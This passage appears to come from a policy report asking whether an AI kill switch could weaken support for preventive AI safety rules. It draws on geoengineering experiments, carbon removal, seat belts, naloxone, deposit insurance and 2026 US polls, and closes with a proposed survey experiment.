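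Someone who pays €2 every round ends up with €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays and the risk is 90%, each player keeps only €4 on average, so the group does much better by paying. But a player who pays nothing while the other five make up the difference keeps all €40. Most groups missed the target, and even at 90% risk only about half reached it.

*Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) tested for moral hazard by adding a fallback to a similar game. The researchers put 120 students into groups of three and gave each student 100 units of experimental money per round to keep or spend on prevention. From the sixth round, about half of the students could also use geoengineering after seeing how much prevention their group had bought. Geoengineering cost nothing but couldn't avert all the damage, and too much of it did harm. The whole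 group got the highest level that any member chose, much as one country could cool the planet for everyone.

Both sets of students spent about 48 units on prevention in the first five rounds. After that, students without the geoengineering fallback spent 32.6 on average and those with it spent 41.0 (*p* = 0.029). People usually contribute less as these games go on, so the fallback seems to have slowed the decline. Groups used about 25% more geoengineering than was best for them, usually because the member who wanted the most decided how much to use. Spending on prevention reduced the need for geoengineering, so it was also a way to restrain that member.

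### When the fallback could make things worse

The technology in the next game was a gamble. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, put 104 people into groups of four that shared 200 tokens, 50 each in the simplest version. Each token in the common fund protected 1% of what every member had left, so 100 tokens protected everything. A player who paid in *c* tokens, in a group that paid in *C* altogether, kept

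(50 − *c*) × *C*/100

If everyone pays 25, everyone keeps 25. A player who pays nothing while the other three pay 25 each keeps 50 × 0.75, or 37.5. In theory, purely self-interested players each pay 10 and keep 16.

In the version with the fallback, any member of a group that had fallen short of 100 tokens could deploy the technology for free. It would either save everyone's remaining tokens or destroy them. A player who cares only about average earnings should deploy it if its chance of working exceeds the share of tokens already protected. When that chance is 90%, members of a group that contributes nothing and relies on the technology can expect 45 tokens each, compared with 25 from full cooperation. The theory therefore predicts no prevention at 90%, and none at 50% if players start with equal amounts. At 30% and 10%, it predicts the same prevention as without the technology.

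| Chance that the technology works | Average paid in by the group | Groups that reached 100 tokens | Players who deployed it when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technology | 77.9 | 7.7% | – |
| 90% | 65.4 | 8.3% | 79.5% |
| 50% | 93.2 | 36.1% | 15.3% |
| 30% | 92.3 | 33.3% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 95.0 | 38.9% | 6.8% |

An unreliable fallback made groups contribute more, and made them four or five times as likely to avert the disaster without using it. They may have feared that a reckless member would deploy the fallback, which nobody could do once the group reached 100 tokens. When the fallback had a 50% chance of success, only 15.3% of players deployed it, but if each of a group's four members independently had a 15.3% chance of deploying it, about half of the groups would have at least one member who did.

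When the technology was 90% reliable, payments fell by 12.5 tokens, or 16%. Cherry and colleagues found that this drop was not statistically significant at group level, but with only 36 plays of the game, they could easily have missed a real effect. The drop is also in the direction that theory predicts. Of the four cases, this one is closest to the off switch most people imagine, which nearly always works and does no harm.

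Few people fear that somebody will press an AI off switch, so this kind of fear probably won't increase public support for prevention. It could affect developers, though, since a company that fears a shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act would have an extra reason to avoid an incident.

### Leaders who expect people to relax

A fallback can also go to waste if leaders wrongly expect it to make people careless. Andrews, Delton and Kline published an experiment on this in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022) and describe it again in *Climate Games* (2024). Four online players were citizens with 100 tokens each, worth a dollar. Together they had to pay in 160 tokens or lose everything. A fifth player, the policymaker, had 60 tokens at stake and could not pay in, but could use geoengineering for free. In this game, geoengineering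 either solved the whole problem or did nothing.

A computer set the chance that geoengineering would work at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and only the policymaker saw it. The citizens then learned whether the policymaker had used geoengineering and decided how much to pay. If a citizen's 40 tokens were needed, paying them guaranteed that the citizen would keep 60. Relying on geoengineering instead would leave an expected 50, because the five probabilities average 50%.

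Citizens paid about the same whether or not the policymaker had used geoengineering. In a second experiment, Andrews and colleagues added groups that never heard about geoengineering. They also didn't tell half of the citizens the possible probabilities that it would work, so those citizens could imagine that it nearly always did. Citizens paid about 50 tokens on average in every group, and very slightly less when geoengineering was part of the game.

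The policymakers acted as if they expected citizens to relax on hearing about a fallback. When geoengineering had a 90% chance of working, 99% of them used it, but when it had a 10% chance, only 39% did, although using it couldn't hurt anyone. Holding back a weak fallback makes sense if citizens would react that way, because the group will probably still need their money. Some policymakers may simply have thought a 10% chance wasn't worth the trouble. But Andrews and colleagues concluded that the policymakers distrusted the citizens, and that this distrust, rather than moral hazard itself, did the damage.

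An official who shelves a modest AI shutdown plan because the public might become complacent could be making the same mistake. The official probably wouldn't find out, because nobody would see how the public would have reacted. Still, a game played for a dollar, in which one person's share could decide the outcome, is weak evidence of how millions of voters would behave.

*Climate Games* also describes a game that suggests another way a fallback could reduce prevention. Four students each had 40 tokens. A computer randomly drew the penalty for failing to avert a disaster, between 1 and 30 tokens, and separately drew the amount the group needed to pay to avert it. Players saw only the penalty, and the researchers told them that the two numbers were unrelated. Yet players who faced a larger penalty guessed that averting the disaster would cost more, and they paid more than would have maximised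 their earnings. If people also make the reverse mistake, those who hear that a shutdown switch would limit the damage from AI may underestimate how much prevention requires and contribute too little.

### How carbon removal became part of the plan

Many governments' plans now count on another climate fallback, carbon removal. It was close to taboo for years, and Hassan and Peterson (2026) recall in *From Taboo to Assumed* that people saw it as an admission of defeat and as political cover for continued emissions. That changed because the world was running out of other ways to limit warming to 1.5°C. Modellers built large amounts of removal into their scenarios, and its role was already settled by the time political bodies formally took it up. Governments therefore came to depend on carbon removal without openly debating how much they should.

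A model in *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios* (Grant et al., 2021) gives an idea of how much prevention the fallback could replace. In the model's cheapest way to limit warming to about 1.75°C, the world emits 28.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030 if carbon removal will be available later, and 12.1 billion if it won't. These figures assume that a cost matters 5% less for each year it is delayed. At 1%, postponing the work is less attractive, and the figures are 20.1 and 10.7 billion.

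This is a substitution effect, but it arises because the model is set up to minimise cost. Governments don't plan like that, so the model can't show that they have cut emissions less because of carbon removal. It is more useful for showing what a cautious planner would do, which is to cut a further 3 to 17 billion tonnes in 2030 if there is even a 20% chance that removal never becomes available. If planners keep expecting removal within ten years and it never arrives, warming overshoots the goal by 0.2 to 0.3°C. If they cut emissions as though removal will never come, and then add it when it does, the world could be up to 0.5°C cooler by 2100.

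Governments' climate plans are often vague about how much carbon removal they assume. Stuart-Smith, White and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of states' dependence on carbon dioxide removal*, reviewed the plans of 71 countries. Sixteen countries expected to burn plant matter for energy and store the carbon dioxide, but only nine said how much they would remove this way once they reached net zero. Twelve planned to capture carbon dioxide directly from the air, and five gave a figure. Finland published two routes to its target. One uses a substantial amount of the plant-burning method, and the other uses none and so needs extremely strict emission cuts. Finnish planners evidently treated removal and prevention as alternatives.

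The world currently removes about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, nearly all of it with trees and forests. Newer methods remove 1.3 million tonnes. Governments are relying on removal as a fallback, but they have not planned enough of it. According to Carbon Brief's *The current state of carbon dioxide removal around the world*, limiting warming to 1.5°C would take 8.75 billion tonnes a year by 2050, and countries' plans fall short of that by more than 5 billion.

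It is much harder to establish whether carbon removal has actually slowed emission cuts. In *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?*, Carton, Hougaard and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research and found that the effect is common in models, but that researchers disagree about the real world, depending partly on whose behaviour they study. Carton and colleagues think studies of individuals are less useful because they tend to leave out the wider political and economic setting.

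The history also has more than one possible explanation. According to Hassan and Peterson, slow emission cuts were part of why governments turned to removal, so the fact that the two occurred together doesn't show which caused the other. A government that could not count on removal might have cut emissions faster, or it might have given up on 1.5°C. Finland's two routes show what its planners thought they could trade, but not what Finland would have done if the plant-burning method had not existed.

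Separate legal requirements for prevention and fallback measures might stop some of the substitution. Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, argue that the effect depends on how governments design their policies, and recommend separate requirements for cutting and removing emissions. Saying that both are necessary probably isn't enough. *Beyond ‘doing both’* (2026) criticises companies and officials for saying this without explaining how much of each they mean, and also calls for separate targets. An AI law could likewise set one requirement for shutdown and another for testing before release, so that a company could not use a better shutdown switch to justify less testing.

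### Drivers who felt safer

In the 1960s the US government began to require seat belts and other safety equipment in new cars. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, used death rates from earlier years to estimate what would have happened without the rules. In 1975 he reported that actual deaths were about as high as his estimate. He concluded that drivers had offset almost all of the benefit by taking more risks, and had shifted some of the harm onto pedestrians.

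Later work has cast doubt on that estimate. A re-analysis found numerous errors in Peltzman's data and showed that his model couldn't predict death rates even for years before the rules existed. Other researchers have found risk compensation in many settings, but it generally cancels less than half of the direct benefit.

One of the better tests came from Canada, where Newfoundland started enforcing a seat belt law while Nova Scotia had none. Belt use rose from 16% to 77% in Newfoundland and hardly changed in Nova Scotia. In both provinces, researchers measured how fast people drove, how closely they followed the car in front, whether they stopped at amber lights and how they turned across traffic. Driving changed in much the same way in both places, except that Newfoundlanders slowed down on expressways, the opposite of what risk compensation predicts. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav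 compared belt use and deaths across American states. They found that belts saved lives overall, though fewer than the government had assumed, and found no significant sign of more careless driving.

A seat belt is a fallback, since it does nothing until the car crashes. The driver bears much of the remaining harm, because a crash hurts them and wrecks the car even when the belt works. People outside the car bear the rest, and the belt doesn't protect them.

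Anti-lock brakes produced a very different result in Munich, where a taxi company fitted them to part of its fleet. The cars were otherwise identical. Over three years, the taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed about as often as the others, or slightly more. The usual explanation is that their drivers relied on the brakes and drove harder. Anti-lock brakes are mostly prevention, because they help a driver avoid a crash. Unlike with a seat belt, the driver can feel them working at every hard stop and can use them to finish a trip sooner. The drivers put themselves, their passengers and everyone else on the road at risk of injury.

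### Patients and drug users

Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can assign protection at random. In the PROUD trial, Sheena McCormack and colleagues offered a daily pill that prevents HIV infection to 544 men in England who had sex with men. Half could start at once and the others had to wait a year. Participants knew which group they were in, which is essential because protection can only lead people to take fewer other precautions if they know they have it.

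Three men who started the pill at once caught HIV, compared with 20 of those who waited. Some men on the pill reported taking more sexual risks, but other sexually transmitted infections were no more common in their group. Any risk compensation was therefore small compared with the benefit. The pill doesn't protect against those other infections, so the men and their partners still had a reason to be careful.

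Naloxone is more like an off switch, because it reverses an opioid overdose that has already begun, and somebody else usually has to give it. American states eased access to the drug at different times, so economists could compare states that had changed their laws with those that hadn't yet. Daniel Rees and colleagues found that easier access was associated with 9 to 11% fewer opioid deaths. Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee found no overall fall in deaths, but an increase in opioid-related theft and emergency room visits.

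Doleac and Mukherjee suggested that a lower risk of dying made drug use more attractive. They also pointed out that people who survive an overdose may go on using drugs, which would raise theft and later overdoses even if nobody had become less careful. Emergency visits could also have risen because more people survived long enough to reach the hospital. Both teams studied a period when the drug supply was changing quickly, so neither result is conclusive. The person using the drug bears most of the remaining harm, including the risk that nobody with naloxone is nearby.

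### Towns behind levees

A levee, an embankment that keeps a river out, can increase losses if people build more homes behind it. Suppose it cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 5% to 1%. Expected losses fall by four fifths if nothing else changes. They return to their old level once there are five times as many homes on the land, and when a flood eventually comes, it will do much more damage.

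People do build behind levees, but it is hard to measure how much of this building the levees cause, since governments tend to put them where a town is already growing. When a flood destroys homes, the residents lose them, but the developer has already sold them, and national taxpayers often pay for much of the rebuilding. A town council can therefore collect taxes from new houses without bearing the full cost of having allowed them. The US government addresses part of this problem by selling flood insurance only in communities that adopt rules for building on flood-prone land.

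### Banks with insured deposits

Among these cases, banking shows most clearly how a fallback can weaken prevention. Deposit insurance promises customers their money back if a bank fails. This prevents panics, but it can also make the bank's owners less careful. Suppose a bank has 5 units of its owners' money and 95 of insured deposits. It can make a safe loan that earns 1, or a risky loan that is equally likely to gain 15 or lose 20. The risky loan loses 2.5 on average. But if it goes wrong, the owners lose only their 5 and the insurer covers the other 15. The owners therefore gain 5 on average from the risky loan, compared with 1 from the safe loan, while the insurer loses 7.5 on average.

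Without insurance, depositors who noticed their bank making risky loans would withdraw their money or demand more interest. Charles Calomiris and Matthew Jaremski studied what happened when deposit insurance removed that pressure in eight American states, which set up their schemes between 1907 and 1917. Only some of the banks in each state could join. Insured banks took more risk than their uninsured neighbours and competed aggressively for their deposits. All eight schemes had stopped operating by 1930.

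Later evidence suggests that regulation makes a large difference. Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that formal deposit insurance tended to make banking systems less stable, especially where institutions were weak. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between neighbouring banks, because countries aren't assigned deposit insurance at random. Regulators now commonly require banks to have a minimum amount of their owners' money at stake, and in the United States riskier banks also pay more for their insurance.

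### When does protection lead to less care?

| Protection | What people gain by taking more risk | Who bears most of the remaining harm | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | A slightly faster trip | The driver | Little |
| Anti-lock brakes in taxis | Quicker trips and more fares | Driver, passengers and other road users | Roughly cancelled the benefit |
| HIV pill | Sex without condoms | The user and partners | Small next to the benefit |
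| Naloxone | More or stronger drugs | The user | Disputed |
| Levees | Land to build on | Residents and taxpayers | Likely, but hard to measure |
| Early state deposit insurance | Profit from risky loans | The insurance scheme and other banks | Clear |

People don't always become careless when they know they are protected. Drivers know when they are wearing seat belts, yet belts changed driving very little. Protection seems to increase risk-taking more when the extra risk is profitable, as it was for taxi drivers and bankers, and when somebody else bears the loss. Rules can limit this effect by making protection conditional on care, as building rules do for flood insurance. These cases differ in many other ways, so the pattern still needs to be checked.

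AI companies meet most of the conditions for risk compensation. They know their own shutdown systems, they can profit from releasing a stronger model first, and outsiders would bear much of the damage from a serious failure. In these respects an AI company is more like an insured bank than a driver with a seat belt. But nobody repays the company for its losses, and shutting down a model interrupts its own business, so it has more reason to avoid an incident than the bank's owners have to avoid a bad loan.

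Banking also suggests how publicity could weaken outside pressure on AI developers. Banks could take more risk because their depositors had stopped watching them. Customers, investors and journalists put some pressure on AI companies to test their models. They might stop if an off switch were well publicised, and a developer could then cut its testing even if its engineers knew that the switch was unreliable. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI.

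So far, almost no rules require AI companies to take precautions in order to receive protection. A law like the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, with no testing requirement, would be a bit like insuring a bank without inspecting its loans.

Governments can also gain from doing less prevention. Light rules may attract investment and help a country keep up with its rivals, while some of the harm from a failure would fall on other countries or on a later government. No higher authority makes a government test its fallback or keep up its prevention. The same is true of carbon removal, but a minister who relies on removal in 2050 will have left office before anyone can tell whether it worked. An AI shutdown system could fail in public within months of its announcement, while the people who promised it are still in power, so they have a stronger reason to find out beforehand whether it works.

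## What do polls and experiments on AI show so far?

American voters want both an off switch for AI and rules to help prevent dangerous failures. The most detailed figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in June. It found that 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, the same figure that Rep. Ted Lieu's office cited for the AI Kill Switch Act. Between 59% and 78% backed federal oversight of advanced AI, depending on the question's wording. Support was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models and highest for mandatory safety and security standards when the only alternative was no regulation.

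The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and in *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) it described its work as educating policymakers and the public about the urgent need for it. But it published the wording of its questions and usually presented each policy alongside the strongest objection to it. Pollsters that don't campaign on the issue have found similar support. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published at the end of September, found that 86% of US adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

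The 86% who wanted an off switch don't necessarily prefer it to prevention, because they only had to agree with a statement. Most of the institute's oversight questions made people choose between two policies. When the institute used an agree-or-disagree statement for prevention, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Given the margin of error of 4.2 points, support for the two measures was roughly the same.

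The statement also described the off switch as guaranteed and left out how it would work. A voter can want such a switch without believing that anyone has built one, so the 86% doesn't measure how many people feel reassured. Some of the 82% might even substitute shutdown measures for prevention. Somebody who wants companies to show that they control their AI might accept a well-publicised kill switch as proof and then stop objecting to the next model.

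### Do the same people want both?

High support for both an off switch and prevention doesn't show that the two are complements, or even that people who want the off switch are keener on prevention than other people are.

The published totals, 86% wanting an off switch and 78% wanting mandatory standards, don't show whether people who want a switch are more or less likely than others to want standards. The totals add up to 164%, so at least 64% of people must want both, and at most 78% can. If 64% want both, then 74% of those who want a switch also want standards, compared with 100% of everyone else. If 78% want both, then 91% of those who want a switch also want standards, and nobody else does.

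*AI Crosstabs* (2026) breaks down the institute's results by gender, party, race, education, 2024 vote and age. The youngest voters were less supportive of both the fallback and prevention than voters overall. Among those aged 18 to 34, 74% wanted the off switch and 50% preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, compared with 86% and 65% of all voters.

They were also less worried about AI, with 41% more concerned than excited, compared with 56% of all voters. General worry could explain the whole pattern, since people who fear AI have reason to want both an off switch and stricter testing, even if hearing about one never affects their view of the other. A table showing how each person answered both questions couldn't rule this out. The age pattern also differs between polls, as the AP-NORC poll found people under 30 more concerned than people over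 60.

People can also agree with a pollster about a risk without treating it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. In the poll, 27% thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters, left AI out of their top two.

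People mostly substitute one safety measure for another when they have to choose between them. A voter who can say yes to every measure in a survey has no reason to drop one. But the same voter may write to Congress only once, or donate to only one campaign, and could then choose an AI kill switch over a testing law without any poll detecting it.

### When voters have to choose

Polls that force a choice between policies come closer to testing whether one measure draws support away from another. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, which would last until research proved them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban. Only 21% chose a ban when they could have mandatory standards instead, while 66% chose the standards.

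The institute found a similar result when it asked about local data centres. 57% supported a ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% when the data centre's AI systems would have to meet safety, security and transparency requirements, along with protections for jobs.

A milder safeguard can therefore take a lot of support away from a drastic one, and people who worry about moral hazard fear that a kill switch would do the same. But a question that allows only one answer makes any two policies compete, even if the voter would like both. The standards were also mainly a form of prevention, and none of the pairings the institute reported included a kill switch, so we don't know how many supporters of a pause would settle for one.

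Support for a pause is much higher when people can only say yes or no. In September, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. It would also permanently ban AI that could surpass human thinking and resist attempts to shut it down. Common Dreams reported that 68% of voters supported the bill, including 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans, while 25% opposed it. Some supporters may have wanted an off switch rather than a pause, since the bill defines the AI it would ban partly by whether people can shut it down.

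When Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of AI development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

| Poll | What people could choose | Share who chose to stop or pause |
|---|---|---|
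| Data for Progress | Support or oppose the Sanders-Casar bill | 68% |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Stop, slow down, or one of two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute | A ban or mandatory standards | 21% |

Across polls, the share of people who want to stop or pause AI development ranges from 21% to 68%. Most of the difference probably comes from the alternatives each poll offered. Comparing polls that asked different questions would not reveal a three- or four-point change in support caused by news of a kill switch.

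### Before and after the summer of 2026

AI kill switches got most of their publicity from July 2026 onwards, so comparing opinion before and after that summer gives a rough test of its effect. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of US adults held that view in February. In the AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% thought that AI was developing too fast, so at first sight the publicity made no difference.

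The two questions were different, though. In Pew's poll, 16% of people said they weren't sure, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost nobody unsure. Excluding the unsure people, 75% of Pew's respondents thought AI was moving too quickly. A drop from 75% to about 65% would be substantial, and in the direction the moral hazard hypothesis predicts. But if the unsure people would have chosen "about right" when pressed, there was no drop.

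Other polls from the same weeks are also a reason for caution. In mid-September, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. The AP-NORC figure three weeks later was 14 points higher. The gap probably comes mostly from differences in who the pollsters interviewed and how they asked, though opinion may also have moved a little.

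Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September, which makes for a fairer comparison. In September, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. But the question doesn't measure how strongly people support prevention. Someone who thinks AI is harmful may still believe that an off switch makes strict rules unnecessary.

Support for regulation had little room to grow. In a Fox News (2026) poll in May, voters already largely agreed that AI needed regulation, and 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans gave priority to protecting the public interest. A pollster who found the same high support in October could easily miss an alarm effect, because many of the people alarm might have persuaded were already in favour.

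The biggest difficulty is that the kill switch was never the only AI news. Lieu and Moran's bill was a response to the Hugging Face breach, and by October people had also heard about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and AI executives' calls for a slowdown. All of this could have made them more worried. President Trump's opposition to a slowdown could have reassured some Republicans. About half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about three quarters of Democrats. If the incidents and warnings raised support for slowing down by five points and the promise of a kill switch lowered it by five, the polls would look the same as if neither had any effect.

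The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, is better placed to measure a change. It interviewed 1,320 adults about AI in June and July, and had asked 1,241 of them some of the same questions earlier in the year. The summer interviews ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Asking the same people the same questions again would avoid the problems of comparing Pew with AP-NORC, but it still couldn't separate the effect of the kill switch bill from that of the breach that prompted it.

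### Do people who trust AI companies want fewer restrictions?

A shutdown plan might reassure people by making them trust AI companies more. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults to examine whether people with more trust want fewer restrictions. Its measure of trust in AI companies combined three questions: one about trust in the companies generally, one about whether the makers of large language models put safety before profits, and one about whether people trusted the creators of an AI to control all its current and future versions. The last is fairly close to asking whether people believe in an off switch.

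People who trusted AI companies more supported restrictions less. Bullock and colleagues compared people with similar backgrounds and similar trust in government and in AI technology. Those with one standard deviation more trust in the companies scored 0.27 standard deviations lower on support for slowing AI development and 0.11 lower on support for banning certain kinds of advanced AI.

When the researchers also adjusted for how dangerous people thought AI was, the link with slowing development shrank to 0.14 and the link with bans disappeared. Trust may therefore lower support by making AI seem less dangerous. The reverse explanation fits equally well, because people who already think AI is dangerous have good reason to distrust the companies and to want restrictions. Respondents answered the survey only once, in 2023, so it can't show whether their trust or their view of the danger came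 first.

The figures still give a sense of scale. If trust really does reduce support, and announcing a shutdown system raises trust in AI companies by 0.2 standard deviations, support for slowing AI would fall by about 0.05 standard deviations. That is close to the largest fall consistent with the results of the best geoengineering experiment.

AI companies' promises that they can switch their systems off might not reassure many people, since Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In the same poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. A company can also use a shutdown system to cut off a criminal, but most of the publicity in 2026 was about stopping rogue AI. That gives less reassurance to people who mainly fear scammers or hostile governments using powerful models.

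People may react differently if the government controls the switch. In Bullock and colleagues' main analysis, those with more confidence in government as a regulator of AI were more supportive of slowing development, by 0.23 standard deviations. A government kill switch that raised this confidence might therefore increase support for prevention. But there was almost no relationship before adjusting for trust in companies and in AI itself, because people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies. A kill switch that raised trust in both might leave support for prevention about the same.

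### An experiment on safeguards

There may be no published experiment yet on how news of an AI shutdown plan affects support for prevention. The most similar experiment comes from research on whether AI systems could suffer.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They asked people to imagine working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel. They told one group that the company had safeguards and norms to make negative or painful experiences less likely for the model, told another that the company had none, and gave a control group no information about safeguards. People then rated their support for the company's project from −2 (strong opposition) to +2 (strong support).

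| What people heard about safeguards | Public, average rating | Public, share in support | AI researchers, average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| They exist | 0.25 | 48% | 0.54 |
| Nothing | 0.04 | 42% | 0.52 |
| None exist | −0.70 | 21% | −0.60 |

Among the public, average ratings with and without safeguards differed by almost a point, mostly because of the effect of hearing that there were none. That lowered the average rating by 0.74 compared with hearing nothing, while hearing that safeguards existed raised it by only 0.21. Across the public and researchers together, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between people told that safeguards existed and people told nothing. For the public alone, a rough calculation puts the plausible effect of hearing that safeguards exist between −0.03 and +0.45, so it may reassure people somewhat. Among the researchers, who probably know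 more about how AI companies work, the averages for these two groups were almost identical.

One explanation is that people assume a company has safeguards unless somebody tells them otherwise. They may well assume the same about off switches. If so, announcing that a company can shut its AI down would add little to what they already believe, and would hardly increase their support for its plans. But learning that the company has no reliable way to stop its AI would shock them. Experts quoted in some of the 2026 coverage doubted that a kill switch would work.

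But the safeguards in this experiment protected the AI model, not the public, and someone who is relaxed about a machine's suffering may care a great deal about their own safety. The safeguards were also a form of prevention, because they made painful experiences less likely. People were rating an imaginary company's project, not a law. Someone can support a project more because of its safeguards and still want the government to test the model before anyone uses it.

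## What study could tell substitution from complementarity?

A survey experiment could test directly whether news of an AI shutdown plan changes support for prevention. Everyone in it would read two short articles, so that no group spends longer reading than another. As in the 2024 survey on solar geoengineering, researchers would assign people at random to one of four groups:

- a control group that reads two articles on subjects other than AI;
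- a group that reads one unrelated article and one about prevention, covering safety standards, testing before release and a possible pause;
- a group that reads one unrelated article and one about a plan to slow, suspend or shut down a dangerous AI system;
- a group that reads the prevention and shutdown articles, in random order.

People who guess a study's purpose may give the answers they think the researchers want. An AI experiment could hide its purpose, as Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo did. They also used a "Bayesian truth serum", which is meant to reward honesty by giving a bonus to people whose answers turn out to be more common than participants predicted. But they admitted that hiding the purpose so thoroughly might make the message too subtle to have any effect.

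The experiment therefore needs a check that reading can change people's views at all. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes one. Besides the articles whose wording they were comparing, the researchers used a "Doomsday" packet about severe, large-scale risks from AI, which they gave to one group. If a packet like that didn't change anyone's views, a lack of response to the shutdown article would be very weak evidence that the article has no effect.

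### Reliable, limited or useless without prevention

The main shutdown article should be neutral, like an ordinary news report. Three smaller groups could read different versions of it. One version would present shutdown as reliable, perhaps by describing drills in which a company stopped its own model within seconds. Another would add that the company cannot reach copies of the model running elsewhere. The last would explain that staff can stop only what their monitors detect, so the plan fails unless the company also tests its models and improves its monitoring.

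These versions matter because people may react more to how well they think a shutdown would work than to the plan itself. In the geoengineering experiments, an optimistic description lowered support for emission cuts, but a more modest one didn't.

The version that says shutdown fails without prevention is partly an argument for prevention, so it might raise support for that reason alone. Researchers should compare its readers with people who read only about prevention, as well as with the control group. If the two versions raise support equally, mentioning the shutdown plan may have added nothing.

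### What to measure

People would rate their support for mandatory safety standards, testing before release, and a temporary pause. Researchers should report the pause separately, because an average of all three could hide opposite changes.

Participants should also divide a fixed budget between prevention, shutdown and something unrelated to AI, such as road repairs, so that extra money for shutdown doesn't have to come out of prevention. Suppose the control group gives $40 to prevention, $20 to shutdown and $40 to roads, while readers of the shutdown article give $30 to shutdown. If those readers give $30 to prevention, the extra $10 has come from prevention. If they still give prevention $40, it has come from roads.

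The survey should end by asking participants to give money or time, for example by donating part of their payment to a group that campaigns for AI testing or by writing to their member of Congress. Recording what those messages ask for would also be useful, because someone who writes to demand a kill switch might otherwise have demanded a testing law.

Researchers would also need to ask what participants believe about the danger, the shutdown plan, and the companies and officials in charge of it. They should ask separately how likely a serious incident is and how bad it would be, because a shutdown plan could make people think an incident is more likely but less severe. Half of the participants should answer these questions after the policy questions, in case thinking about danger changes which policies they want.

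### Why these beliefs can't be controls

Adjusting for perceived danger would have the same weakness as the adjustments in the German carbon-offset experiment, because the article may have changed people's answers.

In a hypothetical study, 300 people read the shutdown article and 300 people in a control group do not. Each group has 100 people who are very worried about AI, 100 who are moderately worried and 100 who are relaxed. Support for a testing law is 90% among the very worried, 60% among the moderately worried and 30% among the relaxed. The article changes nobody's support, but it persuades the moderately worried to call AI dangerous. Without the article, only the very worried call it dangerous.

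Among people who call AI dangerous, support is 90% in the control group but 75% among readers, because moderately worried readers now call AI dangerous too. Among people who don't, support is 45% in the control group and 30% among readers. Adjusting for perceived danger therefore makes the article seem to cut support by 15 points, even though overall support is 60% in both groups and the true effect is zero.

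Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain that this kind of bias can be any size and go in either direction. They found practices that risk it in 35 of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014. Dropping participants who fail an attention check can cause the same problem if the check comes after the article, so participants should take the check before they read it.

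Researchers can still report how the article changed each belief, but that doesn't establish why support changed. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, show that an average effect on a belief can neither prove nor rule out that the belief was the cause. If the article alarms some people and calms others, average worry may stay the same even though worry is changing both groups' support. An unchanged average could rule out worry as a cause only if the article never raised some people's worry while lowering others', which is hard to assume for a shutdown plan. Researchers could also check whether the article's effect disappears after adjusting for the belief, but according to *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026), that test is generally invalid when an unobserved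 factor affects both the belief and the outcome.

Comparing the different versions of the shutdown article is a better way to study causes, because participants are randomly assigned to read that shutdown is reliable. But an article about successful drills may also increase trust in the company that ran them, which could itself affect support for prevention.

### What each hypothesis predicts

| | Average support for prevention | Prevention's share of the budget | Beliefs | Different versions of the article |
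|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Falls | Falls as shutdown's share rises | More people think shutdown works; little extra alarm | The reliable version lowers support most |
| Complementarity | Rises | Rises, with money coming from roads | An incident seems more likely, or people see that shutdown needs prevention | The version that says shutdown fails without prevention raises support most |
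| No effect | Any change is too small to matter | Hardly changes | May change, but without affecting support | All versions give about the same support |
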